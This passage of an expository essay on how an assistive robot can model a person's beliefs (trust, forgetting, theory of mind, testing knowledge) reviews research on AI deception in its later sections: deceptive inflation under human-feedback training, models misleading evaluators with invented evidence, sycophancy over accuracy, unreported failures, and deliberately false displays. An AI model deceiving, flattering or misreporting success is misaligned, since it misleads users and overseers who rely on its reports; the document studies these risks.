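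| Attention | Did she look at the photograph on her phone? | It counts a picture she scrolled past |
| Trust | How often does she think the robot is right? | It stops before she is convinced, or long after |
| Inference | Does she conclude "drawer" from three empty places? | It keeps quiet while she is still puzzled |
| Memory | Will she still know when her sister rings? | She can't answer at the door |

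Sight is the easiest part to model, because a robot that knows where Ana is standing can work out what she can see. But that isn't enough to predict her beliefs reliably. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) tested a robot that assumed users knew exactly what it had seen them see. Compared with the users' own answers about the situation, the robot's predictions scored between 55 and 75 per cent on average. Users apparently noticed most of the important changes quickly but didn't always recall them.

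If the robot is uncertain about any of these parts, it is also uncertain about Ana's belief. Suppose the tap is running and the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to Ana having heard "in the drawer". If she heard it and trusts the robot as before, her probability for the drawer is 0.75, and if she didn't hear it, her probability is still 0.1. The average, 0.62, is wrong in both cases, so the robot has to keep track of both possibilities and the probability of each.

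### What a wrong figure for trust costs

So far Ana has taken the robot to be right nine times out of ten. Suppose the robot goes on planning with that figure, but she privately thinks it is right only six times out of ten and otherwise names one of the three wrong places at random. When it says "in the drawer", her probability for the drawer becomes

0.1 · 0.6 / (0.1 · 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.4/3) = 1/3

The robot expects 0.75. It then shows her the photograph, which she trusts as little as the sentence but regards as independent evidence.

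| What Ana has received | Her probability for the drawer, as the robot predicts it | Her actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The sentence | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| The sentence and the photograph | 0.988 | 0.69 |
| A third independent piece of evidence | over 0.999 | 0.91 |
| A fourth | over 0.999 | 0.98 |

The robot stops after the photograph because it calculates that her probability has passed 0.95. Her probability is actually 9/13, or about 0.69, so by the specification's definition she doesn't yet know where her keys are. The robot also calculates a logarithmic score of −0.02 when the real score is −0.53. It couldn't find the mistake by checking its calculations against each other, since they all use the same wrong figure.

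The size of the error follows from a simple rule. If Ana thinks a source is right with probability t, each independent piece of evidence for the drawer multiplies her odds on the drawer by 3t/(1 − t). This is 27 if t is 0.9 but only 4.5 if t is 0.6, so at 0.6 she needs four pieces of evidence instead of two. After the sentence, a single photograph that she thought was 93 per cent likely to be right would also be enough, raising her probability for the drawer to 0.95.

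Underestimating her trust does less harm than overestimating it. A robot that assumes her trust is 60 per cent when it is 90 per cent tells her two more things than it needs to, which takes a little of her time. Unless time is short, a robot that is unsure of her trust should therefore plan for the lower figure.

The robot can also learn how much Ana trusts it from how she reacts. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) does this for a person and a robot who control a movement together. When the robot announces what it is about to do, the person may ease off, which suggests confidence in the robot, or keep working against it, which suggests doubt. Similarly, if Ana keeps searching after hearing "in the drawer", she opens the drawer first when her trust is above 4/7 (about 57 per cent) and the desk first when it is below that. But she would go to the drawer first whether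 her trust was 60 or 90 per cent, so the robot can't tell which it is from that choice.

Her trust in the robot may also change. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the robot is right 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and then checks one of its statements. If the statement was true, her probability for the 90 per cent figure rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and if it was false, it falls to 0.2. One mistake therefore changes her trust more than one correct statement does, and after an error the robot will probably need more evidence to convince her.

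### Logical omniscience

Both approaches to explicit beliefs usually assume that Ana reasons perfectly. In epistemic logic, if she knows p and knows that p implies q, then q is true in every state she considers possible, so she also knows q. She therefore knows every consequence of what she knows, however long the proof. This assumption is called *logical omniscience*. Klassen and colleagues cite it as one thing that makes models of belief psychologically unrealistic, since people fail to draw inferences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget things.

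The model of Ana's search by elimination depends on logical omniscience. She has found the desk, the coat and the shelf empty, and she would agree that the keys must be in one of the four places. Under this assumption, she now knows that they are in the drawer. But she may be annoyed and thinking about the coat she wore yesterday, and never put the four facts together. A robot that assumes omniscience will say nothing, because it assumes she already knows where the keys are, while Ana searches the desk again.

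*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) builds the assumption into an update rule for people who watch a robot. The person's belief is a set of possible states. After each observation o, the new set contains every state that

- some robot action could have produced from a state in the old set, and
- would have given the person the observation o.

An ideal observer who follows this rule has to consider everything the robot might have done. If the robot could have slipped the keys into the desk after Ana looked there, the desk is a possible location again, and finding three places empty no longer proves anything. The real Ana probably wouldn't think of this. A model that reasons perfectly can therefore be less certain than she is, as well as more certain.

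The assumption causes the most serious errors when the answer to a question depends only on logic or arithmetic. Suppose Ana wants to know whether 8,633 is a prime number. It isn't, because it equals 89 times 97, and this is true in every state she could consider possible. Under the logic, she therefore knows the answer before she asks, and a planner with the goal "Ana knows whether 8,633 is prime" returns the empty plan. Possible states can't represent this kind of ignorance about logical consequences, although they can represent ignorance about where things are.

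A modeller can avoid part of the problem by basing the goal on the sentences Ana explicitly believes. The robot then gets no reward until "the keys are in the drawer" is one of those sentences, even if it follows obviously from her other beliefs. The belief bases that Engesser and colleagues use already separate explicit beliefs from their consequences.

Alternatively, the modeller can give the inference a probability. Let c be the probability that Ana draws the conclusion after the third empty place. If her knowing is worth 1 and speaking subtracts 0.1, the robot should speak whenever 1 − c is greater than 0.1, that is, whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure that she has worked it out.

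### Beliefs about beliefs

The robot is now unsure about several things, including whether Ana heard it, how far she trusts it and what she concluded. An *interactive POMDP*, a model that Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi published in 2005, represents all this uncertainty in one probability distribution. This distribution is the robot's belief, and it covers pairs of a world state and a model of Ana. The model of Ana contains her current belief, how she updates it and how she chooses actions.

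To update this distribution, the robot first works out what Ana would have perceived under each candidate model and how her belief would have changed. It then compares what each model predicts she would have done with what she did, and shifts probability towards the models that predicted her behaviour better.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.5 each to an Ana who trusts it at 60 per cent and an Ana who trusts it at 90 per cent. It says "in the drawer", shows the photograph and watches. Let Ana stay in her chair with probability 0.9 if she has passed 0.95, and with probability 0.2 if she hasn't. She gets up. An Ana with high trust would do this with probability 0.1 and an Ana with low trust with probability 0.8, so the probability of low trust rises to

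0.5 · 0.8 / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.89

The robot can use this result the next time she loses something. It comes late today, because she is already on her way to the drawer and the specification required her to know where the keys were before she had to open anything.

Ana may also have beliefs about the robot's beliefs. If it says nothing about the coat, she might conclude that it thinks she has already looked there. To predict this, the robot needs a model of Ana that contains a model of the robot, which might contain another model of Ana, and so on. Modellers limit this nesting to a fixed depth. The agent at the deepest level treats the other as part of the environment. For example, Ana might treat the robot as a sensor that is right nine times out of ten.

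Each further level of modelling multiplies the number of planning problems. With ten candidate models of Ana, the robot must solve ten planning problems before it can predict what she will do. If each of those models includes ten candidate models of the robot, there are 100 more problems to solve, and another level adds 1,000. The candidates are also hard to list, because a belief about a belief is a distribution over infinitely many distributions.

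One level will often be enough for telling someone where her keys are. Emmons and colleagues define a person who *observes naively* as one who takes what she observes at face value. If a thermometer shows 37 degrees, she acts as if the temperature were 37 degrees and doesn't ask why her assistant let her see that number. The robot can treat such a person's belief as one more hidden part of the state and solve an ordinary POMDP. A second level matters when the robot relies on her to work out why it said so little.

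### Choosing what to show

A robot can also use an observation model to choose which observation to give a person. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) gives the example of a phone that guides a person with impaired vision through a building. The camera detects many objects, but listing them all would overwhelm the user, so the phone names only one. If it says "sofa nearby", a user who knows the floor plan can work out where she is standing, provided that there is only one sofa.

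In *assistive state estimation*, the assistant first computes its own belief q about the state of the world. For each observation it could show, it then predicts the user's resulting belief b, and it picks the observation with the smallest divergence D(q, b). A robot whose reward is the logarithmic score of Ana's belief minimises the same divergence, so the assistant chooses observations by the standard that favoured telling her the truth. The assistant plans only one step ahead and doesn't need to know what the user wants to do with the information.

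The assistant needs a model of how the user forms beliefs, and it can learn one. After each attempt at a task, the user says what she was trying to do. The assistant computes a nearly optimal way to do that task from every state, then looks for the belief-forming process under which the user's actions make the most sense. For example, a pilot's bad steering may have been right for the position she thought she was in.

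*Assisted Perception* (2020), the paper that first reported these experiments, tested the method on 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks the researchers supplied the user model:

- Participants had to recognise a handwritten digit from rows of pixels that appeared one at a time. The assistant chose the most informative rows. This clearly beat showing them from top to bottom, but it beat a random order only narrowly, with an accuracy of 74.2 against 71.7 per cent.
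- In a driving game, the picture froze for five steps out of every ten. The assistant replaced the frozen picture with its own prediction of the current one, and participants stayed on the road much better.

In the other two, the assistant had to learn the model. One was a navigation task on a small grid, where participants had a map and read messages about objects in front of them. The researchers had left some objects off the map without telling the assistant. An assistant that didn't learn kept mentioning these objects, because each stood in only one place and would have shown participants exactly where they were if it had been on the map. The learning assistant found that participants ignored such messages, so it switched to unique objects that were on the map, and participants then reached their goals faster.

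In the fourth task, players landed a spacecraft in a game and tended not to notice when it tilted slightly. The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt on the indicator by a different amount for each player, and players kept the craft more level.

In this last task, a false display was meant to produce a more accurate belief. Ana's robot could do the same. If it is 70 per cent sure that the object is in the drawer and expects her to discount any figure it gives, it could announce 85 per cent so that she ends up at 70. This fails if the robot misjudges how much she discounts, and she may trust it less once she finds out. Reddy's method assumes that users don't change how they form beliefs when the assistant starts to alter what they see, although according to the thesis such changes tended to help in practice. A modeller who wants an honest robot has to exclude false observations explicitly,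 because minimising the divergence doesn't rule them out.

The experiments are also weaker evidence about beliefs than about performance. Reddy points out that nobody could measure the participants' beliefs directly, so some other feature of the assistance may have caused the improvement. The researchers could confirm that beliefs became more accurate only for simulated users. In the two tasks with a learned model, the assisted rounds came after the unassisted ones, so practice could also explain the improvement. However, performance was fairly flat before the assistance began and then rose sharply, which is evidence against that explanation.

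The method learns from actions that depend on beliefs, and Ana may take no such actions if she only wants to know where her keys are. The robot can learn how she forms beliefs from her actions on days when she has to fetch things, and use that model when she is only asking.

### Forgetting

None of the user models in those four tasks includes a memory that fades. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person with such a memory. Its opening example is a person who looks for a misplaced phone in places that seem to make no sense. Her search is reasonable given what she remembers, but she misremembers where she last used the phone.

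In this model, the user keeps an internal copy of her history, and any entry in that copy can change later. She applies Bayes' rule to the copy. She has to recompute her belief from everything she currently remembers, because a memory from last week may have changed overnight. The usual shortcut of updating yesterday's belief with today's observation therefore doesn't work.

An assistant that sees only a person's actions has to infer both how fast she forgets and what she remembers now. The computation needed for an exact answer grows as |S|ᵗ · t!, where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps. With four states and ten steps, this is about 3.8 trillion. Zhu and colleagues approximate the answer by tracking a limited number of candidate forgetting rates and, for each, a limited number of possible memories. With 100 rates and 100 memories per rate, the figure is 400,000.

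The test of this approach used only a simulated user, who sees an object at the start of a T-shaped maze and has to remember it to choose the correct arm at the end. The assistant recovered the user's forgetting rate from fewer than 100 observed steps. It could then learn when a small reminder was enough and when the user needed to be told which way to go. However, the assistant already knew the maze and the general form of the forgetting process.

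Even a crude model of forgetting changes what Ana's robot should do. Suppose the robot tells Ana at noon, her sister comes at six, and each hour there is a 10 per cent chance that Ana forgets what it said. The probability that she still remembers at six is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The robot should therefore tell her again shortly before her sister arrives. Repeating the sentence gives Ana no new evidence, but it can restore a belief she has lost.

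### When a poor model is worse than none

An assistant that adapts to a person using a poor model of them may do worse than one that treats everyone alike. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) tested this with simulated learners in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Each learner wants to open one of four coloured doors and needs the matching key. Some learners see the whole grid, while others see only a five-by-five or three-by-three square of cells in front of them. A teacher watches the learner in a small grid and uses Bayes' rule to infer which door it wants and how much it sees. The teacher then picks a demonstration that shows where things are in a grid nine times as large. The teacher's score is the learner's reward minus a penalty that increases with the length of the demonstration.

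Two of the teachers had a model of the learner. One knew exactly how the learner chose its actions, while the other assumed only that it headed fairly directly for its goal. The table gives average scores for learners with the smallest field of view.

| Teacher | After watching a whole episode | After watching ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how the learner chooses actions | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Assumes a goal-directed learner | 0.54 | −0.03 |
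| Always shows every key and door | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Always gives the demonstration that is best on average | 0.14 | 0.13 |

When the teacher had watched a whole episode, even the rough model helped a lot, but after only ten actions it was worse than no model. In one case, the learner wandered towards the yellow key while exploring. The teacher with the rough model concluded that the learner wanted the yellow door and could see everything, when in fact the learner wanted the purple door and could see only three cells ahead. The teacher with the exact model recognised that a learner who could see everything would have taken a different path.

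Sometimes more watching doesn't help either. In a second test, learners pressed buttons on a toy with 20 buttons, three of which played music. Learners who knew nothing about the toy sometimes behaved exactly like those who knew how many buttons played music, so the teacher could never be more than 50 per cent sure which kind it was watching. Because long demonstrations were penalised, it chose the shorter one, which showed too little to the learners who knew nothing. Ana's robot makes the same mistake when it can't tell whether her trust is 60 or 90 per cent and shows her only what she would need at 90 per cent.

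A model of the person is also less valuable when saying too much does little harm. When Grislain and colleagues cut the penalty for demonstrations to a sixth, showing everything did nearly as well as adapting them to the learner. Telling Ana where her keys are takes a few seconds, so a robot that has just met her should tell her and show her a convincing photograph in any case, and make finer adjustments once it has seen more of her.

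### Real listeners with little time

When time is short, an assistant that says too much about one thing can't say something else. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested an assistant under time pressure with 114 people. Participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers that described four drones, and had to click on any number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four of these problems. A briefing beforehand covered either most of the problems or only a few.

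The comparison used two versions of a voice assistant. One announced every problem in full, in order, until it ran out of time. The other was a planner with a model of what the listener knew. Its goal was to maximise the expected accuracy of the listener's beliefs about what was critical, and it chose its sequence of alerts accordingly. If the listener had been briefed about the battery of drone 3, it said only "battery low". A full alert took one and a half to three times as long.

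The planner relies on the listener to complete the message. If she hears an utterance u, the theory behind it predicts that she gives the meaning p a probability proportional to

S(u | p) · P(p)

where P(p) is how likely she thought p beforehand, and S(u | p) is how likely a sensible speaker would be to say u if p were true. Suppose that the desk and the drawer are in the study and the robot says "in the study". If Ana has already found the desk empty, she can conclude that the keys are in the drawer. If she hasn't, a literal reading takes her only from 0.1 to 0.2. The shorter sentence therefore works only if the robot is right about where she has looked.

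In the drone task, participants understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones and reacted to them sooner. They also detected more problems with the planner and more often called it helpful, without reporting greater mental demand. There had been reason to doubt that people would make the effort to interpret a machine's short messages. Das and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people read less into the same ambiguous message if they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a person, even though they rated ChatGPT's abilities highly.

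The theory predicted that listeners who already knew the most would gain the most, because they could fill in the most. Instead, the gain was greatest for those who had been told little, apparently because the planner used the time it saved to mention problems they hadn't heard about. The researchers used the briefings to control what participants knew, so the study shows the benefit of a good model of a listener, but a household robot would still have to find out what Ana knows.

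### Models that cover the true one

A modeller who can't describe Ana's beliefs exactly may not have to. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to infer what a person values from ratings that reflect what she believes an AI system did. They assume that she thinks in terms of *features*, such as "the robot moved my keys". Let λ_f(h) be the strength with which feature f is really present in a history h, ε_f(o) the strength she believes it to have after observing o, and r_f its value to her. Then

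value of the history = Σ_f λ_f(h) · r_f

her rating = Σ_f ε_f(o) · r_f

Suppose Ana hears a rattle, half believes that the robot has moved her keys, and gives it a rating of −5. If the modeller knows that her belief has strength 0.5, they can infer that moving the keys is worth −10 to her. A modeller who assumed she was certain would infer a value of −5, and the robot would be too willing to move them.

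Getting every ε right is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement. A model *covers* the true one if, whatever the person's values are, some choice of values in the model reproduces both the true worth of every history and her rating of every observation. A model whose features differ from hers still covers the true one if a linear formula translates its features into hers, both for what really happened and for what she believes happened.

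Suppose the modeller uses four features, such as "moved from the desk" and "moved from the coat", while Ana thinks only of whether the keys have moved. Her one feature is the sum of the four, so the finer model can represent it even if the modeller doesn't know that she treats them as one. But if she minds only when the keys leave the drawer, a model with the single feature "moved" can't represent that.

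A finer model needs more data. The rating of −5 determines the only value in the coarse model, but in the finer one, if she suspected a move from the drawer, it determines the value for the drawer and not the other three. Lang and Forré call a model *complete* if the beliefs people form across all observations vary enough to remove this ambiguity. They prove that a complete model that covers the true one can be used in its place.

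The theorem is about inferring values, whereas Ana's robot has to predict a belief, so it doesn't carry over directly. But the idea of including too many candidates rather than too few does. If the robot keeps both 60 and 90 per cent as candidates for her trust, it can correct a wrong estimate later, which it couldn't do if it had fixed on 90 per cent. Lang and Forré did no experiments, but they suggest building covering models in practice from large pretrained models, whose internal representations may be rich enough to contain the features people use.

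### Asking a language model

In 2023, Klassen and colleagues made the simpler suggestion of describing a scene to a sufficiently advanced language model and asking it what the people in the scene would believe. Nobody would have to write rules for taps, earphones and bad moods, because the model has been trained on many stories in which people overhear, misunderstand and forget.

The papers they cited already disagreed about whether this could work. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski proposed that the ability to reason about mental states might have emerged spontaneously in language models. The same month, Tomer Ullman reported that models failed tests of this ability after trivial changes to the stories. In Ana's case, such a change might be making the drawer out of glass. She then sees the keys without opening it, but a model that has only learned how such stories usually go may still predict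 that she is looking for them.

Besides predicting what someone believes, the robot has to decide what is worth mentioning. In the household test by Kolb and colleagues, the language model that made this decision missed more than half of the relevant objects. Das and colleagues cite evidence that generative systems tend to say more than the listener needs and cause more misunderstandings than human speakers do.

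A language model may still be useful as one part of Ana's observation model despite those failures, but its forecasts need checking like any others. The robot can ask it for her four probabilities and grade the reply with a scoring rule whenever she later says where she thinks the keys are. The robot can also test the model by varying the story. If the robot says "in the drawer" in a quiet room, and Ana trusts the robot at 90 per cent, the forecast for the drawer should be about 0.75. If the tap is running too loudly for her to hear, the forecast should go back to 0.1, even though the keys are still in the drawer.

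## Testing whether the person has learned it

A tester has to infer Ana's four probabilities from something observable. After the robot has spoken, the three obvious signs are what Ana says when asked where the keys are, where she goes, and how satisfied she is with the robot. Any of these signs can appear when she doesn't know where the keys are or be missing when she does.

| Sign | What it shows | How it can appear without knowledge | Why it can be missing although she knows |
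|---|---|---|---|
| She says "in the drawer" | She probably thinks the drawer is the likeliest place | She guesses, or repeats the robot's words without believing them | She doesn't feel like answering |
| She walks straight to the drawer | She has some reason to try it first | She follows a hunch, or wants the scissors | She has no reason to get up |
| She is satisfied with the robot | She believes it has helped her | She believes a false answer | She knows the answer but found the robot rude |

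Asking Ana where the object is suits her goal best, because she can answer from her chair. But her answer shows only which place she thinks is most likely. If she trusts the robot at 60 per cent, what it tells her makes her think the drawer is only slightly more likely than the desk, so she names the right place while doubting it. The tester should therefore also ask how sure she is, and grade her reply with a proper scoring rule.

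Satisfaction is the weakest sign that Ana has learned where her keys are, because it depends on whether she thinks the robot succeeded. If she wrongly believes that the keys are in the desk, she has as much reason to be pleased as if she knew where they were.

### Knowledge that never shows in action

Where Ana goes might seem better evidence of her knowledge than what she says, since she can claim to know where the object is without knowing. Alex Flint's post *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), examines the idea that knowledge is whatever produces effective action towards a goal. To make the idea testable, Flint imagines "kidnapping" an agent. At some moment the tester moves it to a different environment and compares its performance there with how it would have performed had it started there. The more the move harms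 its performance, the more it had learned about the first environment.

Flint's example is a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to plan a right turn. If someone replaces the right turn with a left turn at the last moment, the go-kart handles it poorly. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall behaves the same in both cases, so by this test it had learned nothing about the turn.

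Suppose Ana has to fetch her keys. The robot has told her they are in the drawer, she fully believes it, and the tester secretly moves them to the shelf. She checks four places: the drawer, the desk, the coat and the shelf. If the keys had been on the shelf from the start, the robot would have said so and she would have checked only one place. The difference of three shows that she had learned something. With a silent robot, she checks three places in either case, so the difference is zero. It is also zero if the robot says "in the coat" wherever the keys are. The kidnapping test therefore detects whether her information depended on the real location, which a single walk to the drawer can't show.

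Flint then gives a counterexample in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on the map, so it doesn't count as knowledge under the test, although anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map. Flint concludes that the definition is incomplete.

If Ana only wants to know where her keys are, she is in the same position as the ship. She opens nothing, wherever the keys are, so the difference is zero even when she knows. One reader replied to Flint that people credit the ship with knowledge because they expect somebody to be able to read its map. This reply works well for Ana, because a tester can ask her where the keys are. The counterexample rules out defining knowledge by what an agent actually does, but it leaves open defining it by what the agent would do if it had a use for the information.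 The tester's question briefly gives Ana such a use.

Asking the question can also create the knowledge it is meant to detect. If Ana has found three places empty but hasn't yet concluded where her keys are, asking "Where are your keys?" may prompt her to work it out. A long pause before the right answer would suggest that this has happened.

Another reader suggested treating information as a constraint, so that an agent who cannot distinguish two worlds must act the same way in both. When Ana is asked where the keys are, her answers can therefore change with their location only if information about it has reached her.

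### A test procedure

A tester can use this in a series of runs, first with a simulated Ana and then with the real one:

1. Put the keys in one of the four places at random, each with the same probability, before the robot looks for them.
2. Let the robot act. Then send it out of the room and put Ana's phone away.
3. Before she opens anything, ask her where the keys are and how sure she is. Accept "I don't know".
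4. Repeat this with the keys in other places and with other objects.
5. In separate runs, ask her for the first time when her sister is due.
6. Include some runs in which the robot stays silent, for comparison.

A single correct answer is weak evidence of learning, since a random guess among four places is correct 25 per cent of the time. With three objects in independently chosen places, the chance of guessing all three correctly is only 1 in 64. If each place can hold only one object, the chance rises to 1 in 24, because the person can rule out places already named.

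The tester has to choose the places at random because Ana could otherwise use her expectations to guess. If her keys are on the desk as often as she expects, she would be right 40 per cent of the time by always naming the desk. With three objects that follow the same pattern, she would get all three right 6.4 per cent of the time, about four times the 1 in 64 chance she has when the places are random.

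The next table shows how four assistants would do if Ana trusted each of them at 90 per cent and never found out whether it had been right.

| What the assistant does | What Ana answers | Right if the keys fall as she expects | Right if all places are equally frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Always "desk" | 40% | 25% |
| Always says "in the desk" | Always "desk" | 40% | 25% |
| Names the true place, but she hears only half of its sentences | The true place if she heard, otherwise "desk" | 70% | 62.5% |
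| Names the true place, and she always hears it | Always the true place | 100% | 100% |

If the tester left the keys where they usually end up, the assistant that always says "desk" would be right 40 per cent of the time, which looks better than chance. Varying the location reveals the problem, because Ana's answer never changes. Comparing her answers with those she gives when the assistant is silent shows that it has contributed nothing to them. It has also made her beliefs worse, since she is now 95 per cent sure the keys are on the desk. If the keys turn up in each place as often as she originally expected, her average logarithmic score is −3.46 with this assistant and −1.85 without any.

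The number of runs needed depends on the standard. To conclude that Ana is right at least 95 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of error, the tester needs 59 right answers in a row (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). That many runs are easy to do in simulation but tiresome in a household. Even a dozen runs catch serious faults, though. If Ana heard the assistant only half the time, she would answer correctly in all twelve runs about once in 280 attempts.

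The simulated Ana forms her beliefs by whatever rules the modeller has written. If the robot plans with the same rules, it will pass the test even if the rules are wrong, so the simulation tests the robot's policy but not its assumptions about how Ana forms beliefs. The modeller can make the test harder by giving the simulated Ana less trust or worse hearing than the robot assumes. Only the real Ana can show whether the rules describe her, and her stated probabilities are more useful for this than her correct answers. If she names the right drawer but says she is only one-third sure, the robot's estimate of her trust is too high.

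Asking Ana immediately also doesn't test whether she will remember later, since she may answer correctly at noon and have forgotten by six. The tester should ask at noon and at six in separate runs, because answering at noon may help her remember.

The robot has to be absent because it could otherwise tell Ana the answer. Her sister would then still find the keys, but the specification requires Ana to know where they are. The modeller also has to decide whether a note in Ana's own handwriting counts.

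### Learning from approval

Asking fifty-nine careful questions takes far more effort than asking for one rating. Language model developers therefore often rely on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the robot were trained on Ana's ratings, its reward would depend on how well she thought it had done.

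In 2024, Lang, Foote and colleagues, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such training favours when the person sees only part of what happens. Let G be the true return of a sequence of states, and G_obs the return the person expects after seeing her observations. Her overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Let J_obs(π) be the average of G_obs when the agent follows policy π. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher, meaning that the person overestimates it more and it looks better to her.

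Let G be 1 if Ana would name the right place for the keys and 0 otherwise. The keys are in the drawer, and her trust in the robot is 90 per cent.

| What the robot says | True return | Return Ana expects | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the drawer" | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "In the desk" | 0 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0 |

Compared with telling the truth, saying "in the desk" meets both conditions for deceptive inflation. An entropy reward favours this same lie. The definition depends only on errors and expected returns, so it applies whether or not the robot intends to deceive.

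Lang and colleagues consider policies that get the best ratings from the person but aren't truly best. They prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, such a policy must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification* or both when compared with a truly best policy that the ratings don't favour. Overjustification means reducing the person's underestimation in a way that lowers the true return. They give the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work she did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A photograph of the keys would be overjustification if Ana had wanted only a quick hint, but she asked to be 95 per cent sure, so the photograph is part of the task.

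As stated, this theory does not cover Ana's case, because Lang and colleagues let the person's observations depend only on the state of the environment and explicitly leave out systems that report their own results. A modeller can fix this by adding the robot's last sentence to the state.

To fix this, they propose taking the person's beliefs into account when learning from her ratings. In four small tests with a simulated person, this led to the best policy in three where ordinary RLHF did not, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect model of her beliefs may not be enough, because if Ana observes the same thing in two situations, her ratings can't be used to learn how differently she would value them if she could tell them apart.

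Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers are right. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, which they could consult, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They approved outputs from the RLHF-trained models more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, although the share of correct outputs barely rose. On tasks that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators mistakenly approved the output more often after training, by 24.1 points for stories and 18.3 for programs. The trained models had learned, for example, to support wrong answers with invented evidence from the story.

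These figures are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the automatic judge that supplied the reward in the story task was never given the story. The model in training received only the beginning, which they estimated lacked the necessary information in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When they gave the full story to both the judge and the model in training, and also switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. The original authors had told them that limited information was part of a realistic evaluation.

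Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Their criticism makes the 2024 figures a poor estimate of ordinary RLHF's effects. But a judge who has never seen the story is in much the same position as Ana, who has to rate the robot without looking in the drawer. Unlike most of the models in that experiment, Ana's robot can see the right answer, but her ratings give it no reason to prefer that answer.

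### What newer models do

More recent work suggests that pleasing people still differs from informing them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes human feedback as sometimes inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini four styles. In one, the model put accuracy before agreement. In two others it flattered the user to different degrees, and in the fourth it behaved as it normally does.

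On neutral questions, all four versions were about equally accurate. When a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, the normal version 59.6 per cent and the most flattering one 8.7 per cent. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the normal one. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less.

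Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may have sounded colder. They also did not train a model on these ratings. Still, a tester who had only the satisfaction scores would have put the version that best resisted pressure in last place. If Ana insists that her keys must be in the desk, a robot that agrees with her may get a better rating than one that doesn't.

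An assistant's own account of its success also needs testing. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions of failure. A program checked the solutions, so human approval played no part. They repeated the training 20 times with one model. The resulting versions solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures. The average admission rate was close to the model's rate before this training, with ten versions above it and ten below. The training therefore made honesty about failure unpredictable without consistently reducing it.

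In a control experiment, Feng and colleagues taught the model a neutral phrase without a rule for when to use it, and after further training its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. When they tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the question, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly after further training. This suggests that an explicit rule helps a behaviour survive retraining. A household robot will sometimes fail to find the keys, so its designer should make saying "I haven't found them" an explicit part of the task and test every retrained version for it.

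### Learning the answer or relying on the assistant

Ana learns a single fact by accepting a true answer from a reliable source. Her reliance becomes a problem if she accepts false answers just as readily, or if she can't answer without the robot.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how readily people accept false answers. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed some of them with a language model, and could then change their answers. Each participant had either a reliable assistant, which always argued for the right answer, or an unreliable one, which always argued for a wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback,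 the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.

This is a problem for purely epistemic goals. Opening the drawer would show Ana whether the robot was right, but if she only wants to know where her keys are, she gets no feedback until her sister looks, so her trust may have little to do with the robot's record. The tester can give her feedback by revealing the true location after each run. But this changes how much she trusts the robot in later runs, so the series should also include stretches without feedback, which resemble her ordinary evenings.

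Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants could not check them on their own.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
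|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | about 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | about 57% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | about 47% |

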